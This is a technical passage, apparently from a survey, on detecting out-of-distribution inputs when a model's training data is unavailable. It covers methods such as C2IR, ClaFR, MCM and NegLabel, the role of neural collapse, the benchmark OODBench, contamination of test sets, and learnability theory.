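The same formula can therefore be data-free on one model and statistics-based on another. For a ResNet, the four-image score needs only the model file, which contains the means stored by the batch normalisation layers. VGG-19 and most transformers store no such means, so Dong and colleagues had to compute them from the training data when they tested VGG-19 and a vision transformer. Even a network trained with batch normalisation may lose its stored means before release, because software that speeds up finished models often merges the batch normalisation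 layers into the neighbouring weights.

The stored means are also approximate. During training, a typical layer updates its mean after every batch of images, keeping 99% of the old value and adding 1% of the new batch's mean. About half of the final value comes from the last 69 batches, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Those batches are a small sample of a large training set, though a random one if the developer shuffled the data.

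### Generating stand-ins for the training images

A single mean for all classes can't show what a normal cat looks like to the network. C2IR, short for class-conditional impressions reappearing, tries to recover separate statistics for each class by generating images. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, proceed as follows:

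1. Choose a class and start from an image of random noise.
2. Adjust the pixels repeatedly until the network assigns the image to that class and the image's activations match the stored mean and variance at every batch-normalisation layer.
3. Repeat this to make 2,500 images per class, and record their average activations at each layer.
4. For a new input, take the predicted class and measure how far the input's activations lie from that class's synthetic averages. Add up the distances over the layers, giving more weight to layers that strongly affected the class score while the synthetic images were taking shape.

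On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, C2IR averaged 97.5% AUROC over seven OOD sets, compared with 94.8% for energy, and its average FPR95 was 14%, compared with 29% for energy. On CIFAR-100, the hardest set, C2IR's AUROC was 91.1% and energy's was 86.6%. Chen and colleagues' detector did better with the synthetic class averages than with only the stored means, whichever way they weighted the layers.

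The most striking comparison is between C2IR and a Mahalanobis detector that had both ID and OOD images. On three of the OOD sets, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 99.4%, while C2IR averaged 98.9% without any real images. All three sets are fairly easy, so there was little room for a difference. Still, for small images with ten classes, the model itself contained nearly all the information C2IR needed.

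The synthetic images can't simply replace the training set, though. When Chen and colleagues gave them to three other detectors designed for real training data, the detectors' average AUROCs on the same three sets were 87%, 65% and 46%. C2IR also depends on batch normalisation, and generating images takes a lot of computation. At 2,500 per class, ImageNet would need 2.5 million images, about twice as many as its real training set contains.

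### ClaFR

ClaFR, short for classifier-based feature reconstruction, avoids both problems by using only the final layer's weight matrix *W*. In the notation used so far, each row of *W* is one class's weight vector. A singular value decomposition of *W* gives a set of perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a move in that direction changes the logits. Wang and colleagues then compute the score in three steps:

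1. Keep the *m* directions with the largest singular values, with *m* just large enough for them to make up 90% of the sum of all the singular values. These directions form the columns of a matrix *Q*.
2. Divide the input's features *z* by their length, giving *ẑ* = *z*/‖*z*‖.
3. Project *ẑ* onto the kept directions and measure the length of the result: *S*(*x*) = ‖*Qᵀẑ*‖.

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when most of the feature vector lies in directions that the classifier uses to tell its classes apart. ViM also splits features into a main space and a remainder, but it finds the main space by running training images through the network.

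Wang and colleagues present the score as a measure of reconstruction error, which is the part of the features lost in the projection. The two are related by Pythagoras's theorem:

error² = ‖*z*‖² − ‖*Qᵀz*‖²

If every feature vector has length 1, the error is √(1 − *S*²), so a longer projection always means a smaller error and the two measures rank inputs identically. Without the division in step 2, a long vector can have both a longer projection and a larger error than a short one. The paper includes this division in its pseudocode but omits it from the formula for the score in the main text, so implementing that formula gives a different detector.

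The classifier of cats, dogs and horses shows how much this matters. Suppose it has three features and these weight vectors, with no biases:

cat (4, 0, 0), dog (−2, 3, 0), horse (−2, −3, 0)

The singular values are 4.9, 4.2 and 0. ClaFR keeps the first two directions, which here are the first two features, and drops the third feature because it affects no logit. A photograph of a cat has features (2, 2, 1), and a chest X-ray has features (4, 2, 4).

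| | Cat photograph | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "cat" | 8 | 16 |
| Length of the features | 3 | 6 |
| Projection before dividing by length | √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 | √(4² + 2²) = 4.47 |
| Reconstruction error before dividing | 1 | 4 |
| ClaFR score | 2.83/3 = 0.94 | 4.47/6 = 0.75 |
| Reconstruction error after dividing | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both the raw projection and the logits rank the X-ray as more normal than the cat. After the division, the cat has the higher score because only a small part of its feature vector lies outside the space the classifier uses.

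### How ClaFR performed

Wang and colleagues tested ClaFR with ImageNet as the ID data and five OOD sets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and ImageNet-O. Some of their printed averages differ by up to 1.2 points from the averages of the individual results, so the table below uses recalculated averages. The table includes NECO, which compares an input's features with the main directions of variation in the training features.

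| Detector | Uses training-set statistics? | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | MobileNet AUROC | MobileNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaFR | No | 89.2% | 41.8% | 83.6% | 54.2% |
| ASH-P | No | 86.5% | 48.8% | 82.9% | 56.8% |
| Highest logit | No | 85.4% | 53.9% | 80.5% | 67.9% |
| Energy | No | 85.0% | 49.8% | 75.1% | 71.5% |
| Highest probability | No | 82.0% | 58.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |
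| NECO | Yes | 86.8% | 50.1% | 80.2% | 71.0% |
| ViM | Yes | 83.6% | 68.4% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| k-nearest neighbours | Yes | 83.5% | 49.9% | 81.9% | 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 61.5% | 81.7% | 45.9% | 87.3% |

ClaFR had the best average by both measures on both networks. It led in AUROC by 2.4 points on ResNet-50 and 0.8 on MobileNet. The lead was 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

Nearly all of ClaFR's advantage over ASH-P on ResNet-50 comes from two test sets. ClaFR beat ASH-P by more than six points on Textures and more than seven on ImageNet-O, but the two methods were within about a point of each other on the other three sets.

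The comparison also leaves out strong competitors. Wang and colleagues tested only ASH-P, calling it the optimal version, although Djurisic and colleagues had found it by far the weakest of the three ASH versions. On MobileNet, ClaFR averages 87.4% over the four OOD sets that both papers used, while Djurisic and colleagues reported 92.1% for ASH-B. The energy detector scored 81.5% in one paper and 84.9% in the other, so the experiments weren't identical, but this 3.4-point difference is smaller than ASH-B's 4.7-point lead. ASH-B would probably have beaten ClaFR in a direct test on this network.

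The Mahalanobis result is similarly weak evidence against premise 2. Müller and Hein showed that dividing features by their length can greatly improve that detector, especially on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 was also trained this way, but their results show no sign that the Mahalanobis detector benefited from this change.

ClaFR's practical advantages are clearer. Once the network had computed the features, scoring an image took about 0.012 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds for nearest neighbours. Detection was consistently good when the kept directions accounted for about 80% to 95% of the sum of singular values, so the exact cut-off within that range matters little. After fine-tuning a model, a user can decompose its new final layer, whereas class means supplied by the original developer would be out of date.

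### Why weights can stand in for class means

ClaFR assumes that ID features lie close to the space spanned by the class weights. The best explanation for why they might is **neural collapse**, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found in image classifiers. It appears when training continues after the network already labels practically all of its training images correctly. In this late phase, four things happen together:

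- The features of the training images in each class bunch up around their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all features, approach equal lengths and equal angles, spread as far apart as possible.
- Each class's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, again measured from the overall average.
- The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

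With three classes, each pair of means is 120 degrees apart, roughly like the weight vectors in the animal example. With 1,000 classes, the means are almost perpendicular. Papyan and colleagues measured the pattern in three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets, including ImageNet.

ClaFR is plausible because the final layer's weights align with the class means, so a user can read the directions of the means from that layer without seeing any training images. This alignment also explains why Begon and Geurts found that the angle to the predicted class's weights worked as an indicator.

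However, the weights don't supply everything a Mahalanobis detector needs. Under neural collapse, *W* gives the directions of the class means from their common centre, but not the centre's location. *W* also contains no direct record of how features vary around each mean, which the covariance matrix describes.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 whose features collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images didn't show the same collapse on the test images. A detector has to judge new images, so the missing covariance still matters. If the features collapsed completely on those images too, there would be no variation left to record.

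Collapse can also be partial. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), it begins before the late phase of training and progresses gradually. ClaFR's way of choosing directions works only if the collapse is incomplete. In a fully collapsed network with 1,000 classes, *W* would have 999 equal singular values, so any choice of 90% of them would be arbitrary, and ClaFR would discard a tenth of the space that separates the classes.

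ActSub, a detector by Zöngür and colleagues, decomposes the final weights as ClaFR does, but also examines the part of the features that lies in the directions ClaFR drops, which barely affect the logits. Zöngür and colleagues argue that training on classes has little influence on these directions, so the directions retain general information about the input that can reveal large shifts. ClaFR measures only how much of the feature vector lies in them. To judge whether that part looks normal, ActSub compares it with the same part of the features from 10% of the training images, which makes it a statistics-based detector.

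### Models that ClaFR doesn't suit

ClaFR needs a final layer with one weight vector per class. An image encoder released without a classifier has no such layer. CLIP has no fixed class weights to decompose either, because the user supplies the class names.

The number of classes relative to features also matters. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many feature directions have no effect on the logits of ResNet-50 or of MobileNet, which has 1,280 features. A vision transformer with 768 features has no such directions, because 1,000 weight vectors can span all 768 dimensions. If ClaFR kept every direction for this model, each input would score exactly 1. The 90% rule still removes some directions, but all of them may affect the logits, so a large component in the removed directions is weaker evidence that an input is OOD. The definition of neural collapse used by Papyan and colleagues also assumes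 at least as many features as classes.

Language models are an extreme case. Their final layer has a weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, but only a few thousand features. The classes are possible next tokens, so even a perfect match with the space spanned by the weight vectors wouldn't show that a question is on a topic covered in training.

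## What in-distribution means when the training set is unknown

Suppose an online shop runs a customer assistant on a large text-and-image model whose developer hasn't disclosed the training data. Three messages arrive. The first is a refund question in a language with few speakers. The training data contained some text in that language, but too little, so the model's reply is garbled. The second is a photograph of a coffee machine that went on sale last week, which the model describes well even though it never trained on a picture of it. The third is a chest X-ray with a request for a diagnosis.

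Which of these inputs is OOD depends on what "in-distribution" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways:

- **Covered**: the training data contains the input, or enough others like it.
- **In scope**: the user of the model, here the shop, has declared such inputs normal for the task.
- **Handled correctly**: the model gives the right answer.

| Message | Covered? | In scope? | Handled correctly? | What the shop wants |
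|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund question in a rare language | Yes, thinly | Yes | No | Pass it to a person |
| Photograph of a new coffee machine | Not this machine | Yes | Yes | Answer it |
| Chest X-ray | Probably, as the web has many | No | Perhaps | Decline it |

A detector that perfectly separated covered inputs from the rest would accept the refund question and the X-ray and flag the photograph of the coffee machine, which is the opposite of what the shop wants in all three cases. A coarser detector might accept the photograph because it resembles coffee machines in general, but it would still be wrong about the other two messages.

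### Which meanings need the training set

Only coverage requires information about the training data. The shop decides the scope and can express it as a list of topics or a file of past messages. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) use "in-distribution" to mean within scope. A provider gives a language-model agent a scope, and the paper's detector learns from examples inside it, whatever text the model originally trained on.

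To check correctness, the shop needs questions with known answers. It could collect 200 messages in the rare language and pay a speaker to grade the replies, without access to the training data or even the weights. But this only tests the kinds of input that someone thought to include, and people install detectors largely for inputs that nobody anticipated. Coverage is still attractive for those inputs because models often do worse far from their training data, and if you had that data, you could check how unusual an input is without knowing the right answer to it.

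A shop that wants to keep X-rays out therefore loses very little when the training data is undisclosed, but someone who wants a general warning about unfamiliar inputs loses the most direct way to get one.

The data-free scores don't correspond neatly to any one meaning of "in-distribution". For instance, tests by Krumpl and colleagues showed that the highest softmax probability partly tracks correctness. An outsider can test whether a score predicts errors or separates in-scope messages from others, but not whether it tracks coverage.

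### Why coverage blurs for language models

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, a paper on detecting OOD text, define an input *x* as OOD if

*p*₍ID₎(*x*) < ε,

where *p*₍ID₎ is the probability density of the training inputs and ε is a cut-off. For a classifier trained once on one labelled dataset, it's at least clear which distribution *p*₍ID₎ describes. For large language models, Hofmann and colleagues list three difficulties: the training data is proprietary, it's so broad that text outside it is hard to find, and training in several phases makes *p*₍ID₎ ambiguous.

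When a training set is broad, it is hard to choose a cut-off for what counts as in-distribution. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and a rare language makes up one millionth of them, the training set still contains 15 million tokens of that language, roughly a hundred novels. A cut-off based on share would probably exclude the language, while one based on the amount of text might include it.

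Training in phases creates a different problem, because an input can be typical of the data in one phase and unlike the data in another. A developer typically trains a model to continue web text, then to imitate example conversations, and then to produce replies that people rate highly. A passage from an old forum page is typical of the web text but unlike the conversations. Pooling the data from all the phases doesn't help much. If the conversations come to a billion tokens, they make up less than 0.01% of the pool, even though they strongly affect how the model answers customers.

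Models can also lose general abilities when developers specialise them through further training, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. The finished model may then fail on inputs that its early training data covered.

The experiments in *AP-OOD* show that whether a text counts as ID depends on the training phase. Hofmann and colleagues used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles, and counted BBC articles as ID and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as OOD. Their detector, which learns from the ID articles, lowered FPR95 from 74.2% for the best earlier method to 12.9%, a large improvement in telling the fine-tuning data from other news. But PEGASUS had already been pretrained on a vast amount of web and news text, which may well have included CNN articles. PEGASUS's pretraining data also included C4, a public collection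 of web pages that Hofmann and colleagues used as a source of example outliers for another version of the detector. A web page that was ID for pretraining could therefore be treated as OOD for fine-tuning.

Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Broad pretraining hadn't prevented the failure, so in this case the fine-tuning data seems to be a better reference than the pretraining data for what counts as in-distribution.

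In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided the ambiguity by training a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on data they knew completely. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. It should contain no spelling mistakes, so typos were outside the model's training data. They then added typos to new stories, at most one per word. The model reads text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't also change how the software split words into tokens.

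To see what the typos did inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. It used nearly 30% more patterns when every word had a typo than it did for clean text, and the number of patterns rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words.

Suresh and colleagues then added the same kind of typo to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and tested models trained on far more text. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. They call these inputs OOD as well. We know that the small model's training data lacked typos, but web text is full of them, and the lower scores are not evidence that either developer removed them from the larger models' training data.

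### How OODBench treats closed models

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built *OODBench*, an OOD test for vision-language models. They argue that nobody can verify which categories are missing from web-scale training data, so they apply the term "OOD" to pairs of an image and an object name. A pair is OOD if the object is incidental to the scene, like a book in the background of a living room, or has an unusual form, like a skateboard shaped like a cake. Books and living rooms are both common, but the assumption is that training did little to connect this picture with the word "book".

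The candidate pairs came from four public collections of labelled photographs and street scenes. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each object name matched its image. A model flagged a pair if the score was below 0.05 or some other category scored higher. Pairs flagged by both models went into a hard set, and those flagged by only one went into an easier set. People checked samples of the results.

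For each image-object pair, the model answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the image contains the object and whether it does not. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 92.0% on in-distribution pairs and 65.1% on the hard set, and Gemini scored 91.1% and 63.5%.

To show that the pairs lay outside the training data, Lin and colleagues started with models whose data they could inspect. From 93 candidates, they chose 50 that had trained on COCO, one of the four image collections, and had sufficiently detailed public lists of training data. They applied their selection rule to COCO's training images and searched the text that accompanied those images in each model's training data. A pair counted as overlap if any caption, question or description named the object. The upper estimate of overlap was at most 5% for 49 of the 50 models, but at most 2% for only 27.

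This absence is narrow, because the models had trained on COCO photographs and the text only lacked a mention of one object in a given photograph. Under the ordinary meaning of coverage, many of these images would be in-distribution. The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, and a statistical comparison suggested that the flagged pairs there follow nearly the same distribution as those from the training images.

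Lin and colleagues had no training text to search for GPT-4o and Gemini, so they compared behaviour instead. They first confirmed that both models did worse on the OOD pairs by more than chance could explain. Then they checked whether the drop in accuracy was similar to the average drop for two versions of InternVL, an open model. GPT-4o's drop differed from that average by between 4.7 and 6.1 percentage points, which was within the 7.0-point tolerance, so it passed. Gemini also passed.

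The tolerance came from the spread between the two InternVL models' drops. If those drops had been close enough to give a tolerance of 4 points, GPT-4o would have failed. The test gets easier to pass as the reference models disagree more, which is odd for a test of similarity. Two models from one family are also weak evidence of how open models behave.

### Is it circular to treat poor performance as a sign of OOD?

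Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't show that the pairs were missing from GPT-4o's training data, because models make mistakes for many other reasons. Suppose a model's training data doesn't cover 100 of 1,000 inputs, and the model gets 40% of those wrong and 15% of the rest. It makes 40 mistakes on the uncovered inputs and 135 on the others, so only 23% of its mistakes are on uncovered inputs. It also answers 60 of the uncovered inputs correctly.

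An appendix to *OODBench* contains a direct test of the problem. Lin and colleagues used a standard object detector to find COCO objects that were difficult to recognise, which they regard as hard but ID. They compared accuracy on these with accuracy on their hard OOD set from COCO:

| Model | ID | Hard OOD set | Difficult ID objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 74.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.9% | 78.3% | 64.3% |
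| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 70.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini | 91.9% | 66.8% | 85.9% |

Five of the nine models tested did worse on the difficult in-distribution objects than on the out-of-distribution pairs, so you can't infer from a fall in accuracy which kind of input caused it.

Lin and colleagues reply that the two sets affect models differently. Accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points on the OOD pairs and by 6 to 33 points on the difficult ID objects, so the drop varied less between models on the OOD pairs. The models that lost most on one set tended to lose less on the other, and only 206 of the 5,079 OOD pairs, about 4%, were also in the set of difficult objects.

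That is good evidence that the two sets contain different kinds of difficulty, but weak evidence that one kind comes from gaps in the training data, because the selection method could also explain the pattern. The difficult ID objects were selected using one object detector, whereas two models had to agree on each hard OOD pair. Pairs that are hard for two models are more likely to be hard for others too.

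*OODBench* avoids the completely circular procedure of collecting inputs that a model gets wrong, calling them OOD and then reporting that the model does badly on OOD inputs. The models that select the pairs are not the ones under test, and for open models the search of training text provides evidence that doesn't depend on accuracy. For closed models, performance is the only evidence, so the test can establish only which inputs they handle badly. That is still useful to a company that needs GPT-4o to notice incidental objects in photographs, since the model got about a third of the hard questions wrong, whatever the cause.

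### Test images that were already in the training data

Undisclosed training data also makes it harder to evaluate detectors. The usual OOD test sets are public, and many of their images come from the web. A large model may have trained on the same images, or on thousands of near-identical ones.

Suppose a detector recognises coverage perfectly, giving every covered image a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0. An evaluator tests it on ID images that are all covered and on an "OOD" set, 40% of which was in the pretraining data without the evaluator knowing. The detector wins every comparison with the other 60% and ties with the 40%. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is

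0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%.

A score of 80% could come from a perfect detector on a contaminated test or a mediocre detector on an uncontaminated one. An evaluator can't tell which without knowing what the model trained on. On the contaminated test, a detector that only recognised the photographic style of the OOD set could score higher than the perfect detector.

Contamination can also raise scores. ImageNet-O's images come from the full ImageNet collection, excluding the 1,000 standard classes. The vision transformer that Wang, Li and colleagues used to test ViM was pretrained on that larger collection, so it had probably learned from many of the ImageNet-O images under their correct labels. That may have made them easier to separate from the standard classes. It might also partly explain why the energy score did so much better on this network than on BiT, but the two networks differ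 in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the pretraining contributed.

If a classifier saw ImageNet-O images during training, whether a detector's result on them counts as inflated depends on what "in-distribution" means. If it means that the classifier has a class for the image, ImageNet-O is still a valid test of that classifier, though the result may not carry over to images it hasn't seen. If it means that the image is familiar from training, the test is invalid.

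Photographs taken after a model's training ended can't be exact copies of its training images, but the training set may still cover them. A new photograph of an ordinary cat, for example, is very similar to millions of old ones. For closed models, evaluators can label test images by scope or by correctness, but they are usually guessing when they label an image "not covered."

### What learnability theory says

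Theorists have asked whether a detector with access to the training distribution could learn to recognise OOD inputs without being told anything about them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that can draw any number of ID examples but gets no OOD examples. Detection is learnable if, given enough ID examples, the learner's error rate gets as close as desired to the best possible rate, with high probability.

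If ID and OOD inputs overlap, no detector can be perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even having no overlap isn't enough, extending negative results that Fang and colleagues published in 2022. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where the OOD inputs could lie. A detector that accepts the gaps may accept nearly every OOD input, while one that rejects them may reject nearly every new ID input.

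They also prove that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) across all such cases. With α = 10%, that limit is 9%, while a system with no detector, which accepts every input, has an error rate of 10%.

Detection becomes learnable with extra assumptions about the two distributions:

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
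| A gap of at least a known size between ID and OOD inputs | Yes |
| ID or OOD inputs have a smooth density, with a known limit on how fast it changes | Yes |
| The ID region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The ID region is convex and ID inputs have a density, so they can't concentrate on its edge | Yes |

In the three positive cases, the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution. A limit on the size of the ID region makes it possible to fix that number in advance when the gap is known or the density is smooth, but not in the convex case.

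Detection is simple when the gap between ID and OOD inputs is known. Suppose each input is a single number, the ID examples are 1, 3 and 6, and every OOD input is more than 1 away from every possible ID input. The detector accepts everything within 1 of an example, so it accepts 0 to 4 and 5 to 7. It never accepts an OOD input. It may wrongly reject an ID input at 4.5, but more examples will make such errors rarer. This resembles nearest-neighbour detection, except that the theorem requires the size of the gap in advance, and nobody knows the size of the gap between photographs of animals and everything else.

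All these results assume access to ID examples. Without them, and without a trained model, there is nothing to learn from. Imagine that half of the inputs are animal photographs and half are X-rays, and you don't know which half is ID. Your rule flags a share *a* of the animals and a share *b* of the X-rays. Its error rate is

(*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 if the animals are ID, and (*b* + 1 − *a*)/2 if the X-rays are ID.

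The error rates in the two cases always add up to 100%, so a rule that is wrong 10% of the time in one case is wrong 90% of the time in the other.

A released model can break this symmetry, because a network trained on animals has different weights from one trained on X-rays. But using that difference requires assuming something about how training changes a network, such as that ID inputs produce larger logits or that their features align with the class weights. Garov and Chaudhuri analyse a learner that receives examples but no trained model, so their theorems neither guarantee that data-free detection works nor rule it out.

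## Replacing the training set with a reference the user chooses

A user who can't see a model's training data can still describe the inputs they expect. They might have a list of class names, a folder of scans, a thousand past customer messages or a model they fine-tuned for the task. Any of these can serve as a **reference set** for a detector. The argument for data-free detection holds only if these substitutes perform worse than data-free detectors or cost too much to collect. The cost of collecting them varies enormously.

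| Reference set | What the user supplies | What the detector runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | A few words per class | An image-text model such as CLIP |
| Labelled sample | Images of every class, with labels | The classifier's internal activations |
| Acceptable text | About 1,000 examples or more | Separate text-embedding models |
| Fine-tuning data | Often nothing beyond the fine-tuned model | That model and the base model it came from |

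### Class names

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, and a photograph's embedding is usually close to that of a phrase describing it. A user can therefore build a classifier by typing class names, without any example images, which is called **zero-shot** classification.

The simplest zero-shot detector is maximum concept matching (MCM), which dates from 2022. Write *z* for the image's embedding and *r*₍y₎ for the embedding of a phrase containing class name *y*. The score is the highest softmax probability over the similarities:

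*S*(*x*) = max₍y₎ exp(*z*·*r*₍y₎/τ) / Σ₍y₎ exp(*z*·*r*₍y₎/τ)

Here τ is a temperature, not the threshold. The table shows the score for three images, using invented similarities and τ = 0.01. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the same value of τ in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*.

| | "cat" | "dog" | "horse" | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 99.7% |
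| Chest X-ray | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 51% |
| Another chest X-ray | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 99.7% |

MCM gives the X-ray in the middle row a low score because no name fits it much better than the others. Softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so MCM gives the other X-ray the same score as the cat, even though "cat" fits the X-ray much less well.

A later detector, NegLabel, fixes this by adding words for things the user doesn't expect. The user still supplies only class names, and NegLabel picks 10,000 words unlike any of them from WordNet, a large lexical database. The score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the user's class names. If "radiograph" is one of the added words and its similarity to the second X-ray is 0.27, the three animals' share falls from 100% to 0.09%.

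Hu and colleagues compared these detectors with older ones that needed ImageNet's training images. All the results in this table use the same CLIP image encoder, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data.

| Detector | Reference | AUROC, four usual OOD sets | FPR95, four usual OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Class names | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | Class names and 10,000 other words | 94.2% | 25.4% |
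| k-nearest neighbours | Training images | 91.0% | 42.2% |
| ViM | Training images | 87.8% | 50.2% |

Class names alone did about as well as the training images here, and with the extra words they did better. That is strong evidence against premise 3, at least for OOD images that look very different from the ID ones. NegLabel's best result, an FPR95 of 1.9%, was on iNaturalist. WordNet lists many plants and animals, so the added words probably described many of the iNaturalist photographs well.

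On the harder near-OOD sets, MCM's AUROC fell to 60% and NegLabel's to 75%. GEN, which needs no reference, reached 79% on a conventional ImageNet classifier. Part of this gap comes from the models, since the conventional classifier labelled 82% of ImageNet images correctly, against 66% for CLIP with class names. But replacing the training images with class names also means relying on CLIP, so the user faces the same difference in accuracy.

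*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* found that detectors of this kind tolerate ordinary image noise but are highly sensitive to how the user words the prompt. Hu and colleagues used a template from earlier work, which produces phrases such as "The nice cat". A user with no images can't test whether another wording would work better.

### Text embeddings as stand-ins for images

Hu and colleagues argue that better wording can't fully solve the problem, because a text embedding is the wrong kind of vector to represent a class of images. Their proof starts from the ideal case in which someone has labelled images and picks the class vectors, or prototypes, that classify them best. Each ideal prototype is a weighted sum of image embeddings, so it lies in the space *V* that those embeddings span. A text embedding may lie partly outside *V*. If the part inside has length *p*, the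 squared distance between the text embedding and the ideal prototype is at least

2(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.8, the distance is at least 0.63, on a scale where the vectors themselves have length 1.

The proof establishes less about detection than it appears to. The part of a text embedding outside *V* is at right angles to every image embedding in *V*, so it contributes nothing to *z*·*r*₍y₎ and only shortens the part inside *V*. The bound can also be zero. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions here, and a few thousand varied photographs might span all of them, in which case no text embedding could lie outside *V*.

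The better evidence comes from what happened when Hu and colleagues moved the prototypes towards real images. Their repair uses the unlabelled images that arrive while the detector is running:

1. Start with the text embeddings as prototypes.
2. When an image arrives, compute its MCM score. If the score is below 0.95, leave the prototypes alone.
3. Otherwise, treat CLIP's own class probabilities as if they were labels and move the prototypes a small step to fit them. The steps shrink as more images pass the test.
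4. Score the image with the updated prototypes.

With class names only, this cut average FPR95 from 43.9% to 30.5%. AUROC rose only from 90.8% to 92.1%, and on Places it fell by almost two points. Combining the repair with NegLabel's extra words lowered FPR95 to 12.8% and raised AUROC to 97.8%. Near-OOD AUROC rose to 86%, above that of every conventional classifier in the comparison.

Besides having better class prototypes, the combined version benefits from updating its prototypes for the unexpected words with images it confidently judges to be OOD. In a benchmark, those images all come from one collection at a time, so the detector gradually learns what that collection looks like. A user whose unexpected inputs have little in common would probably gain less.

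### When most of the stream is out-of-distribution

Learning from incoming images is risky because the detector's own confidence test determines which images it learns from. Suppose 80% of ID images and 1% of OOD images pass the test. In a stream of 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, 8,000 of the 8,100 accepted images are ID. If the stream has only 100 ID images among 10,000 OOD ones, the detector accepts 80 ID images and 100 OOD ones, so more than half of the images it learns from are OOD.

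In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the mixture of ID data (ImageNet) and OOD data (SUN). AdaNeg stores confidently judged test images as additional prototypes. CoEvo, their own method, does the same and keeps adding unexpected words based on the images. The table gives FPR95.

| ID to OOD images | NegLabel (doesn't adapt) | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
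|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 21.6% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 20.5% | 14.0% | 6.7% |
| 1 to 100 | 23.0% | 28.0% | 17.0% |

At a ratio of 1 to 100, AdaNeg did worse than NegLabel, which never adapts. The results at that ratio are imprecise because the test mixture contains only 100 ID images and the threshold depends on the five with the lowest scores. NegLabel's results varied by six points across the mixtures tested, though the detector stayed the same. But AdaNeg's FPR95 rose from 8% to 28%, which is too much for that imprecision to explain.

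CoEvo stayed ahead throughout, so a more careful method can limit the damage. But it didn't help much with hard, near-OOD cases, where its AUROC was 75.4%, practically the same as NegLabel's.

The order of images mattered less than their proportions. When Hu and colleagues sent their detector all the OOD images before any ID ones, FPR95 rose by only one point. An attacker who could flood the system with chosen images would be a harder test.

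### A small labelled sample

Prototype Fusion, the detector that Gul and colleagues build from class averages, compares inputs with those averages at several depths of the network:

1. Run each labelled image through the network. At each of the last three blocks of layers, average the activations over all positions and divide the resulting vector by its length.
2. Average these vectors within each class and rescale the result to length 1. This gives one prototype per class and block.
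3. For a new input, find its highest cosine similarity to any prototype at each block.
4. Average the three similarities. A high average means more ID.

On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, ID images scored close to 1 at every block, while OOD images mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.90, and their scores fell in deeper blocks. Using three blocks worked better than using only the last one on all three ID datasets tested, and equal weights worked best.

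With ImageNet as the ID data and a ResNet-50, the method had the lowest average FPR95 of 12 detectors, 43.0%, and the second-best AUROC, 87.0%. But the comparison with data-free scores is hard to trust. Energy had an AUROC of only 50% and ReAct 27%, while Djurisic and colleagues reported 86% and 93% for the same scores, architecture and OOD collections. The two ResNet-50s, or the way the researchers ran them, must have differed substantially. ASH-B, which needs no sample, beat both scores in the test by Djurisic and colleagues. So these results are not good evidence that a labelled sample beats the best data-free score on this architecture.

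Even a "small" sample can also mean thousands of labelled images. Gul and colleagues report good results with 5–10% of the training set, but on ImageNet AUROC kept rising up to about 25%. Five per cent of ImageNet is about 60,000 labelled images, or 60 per class, and 25% is about 300,000. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, but 10% of its training set is still 5,000 images. A hospital could plausibly label that many scans, but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

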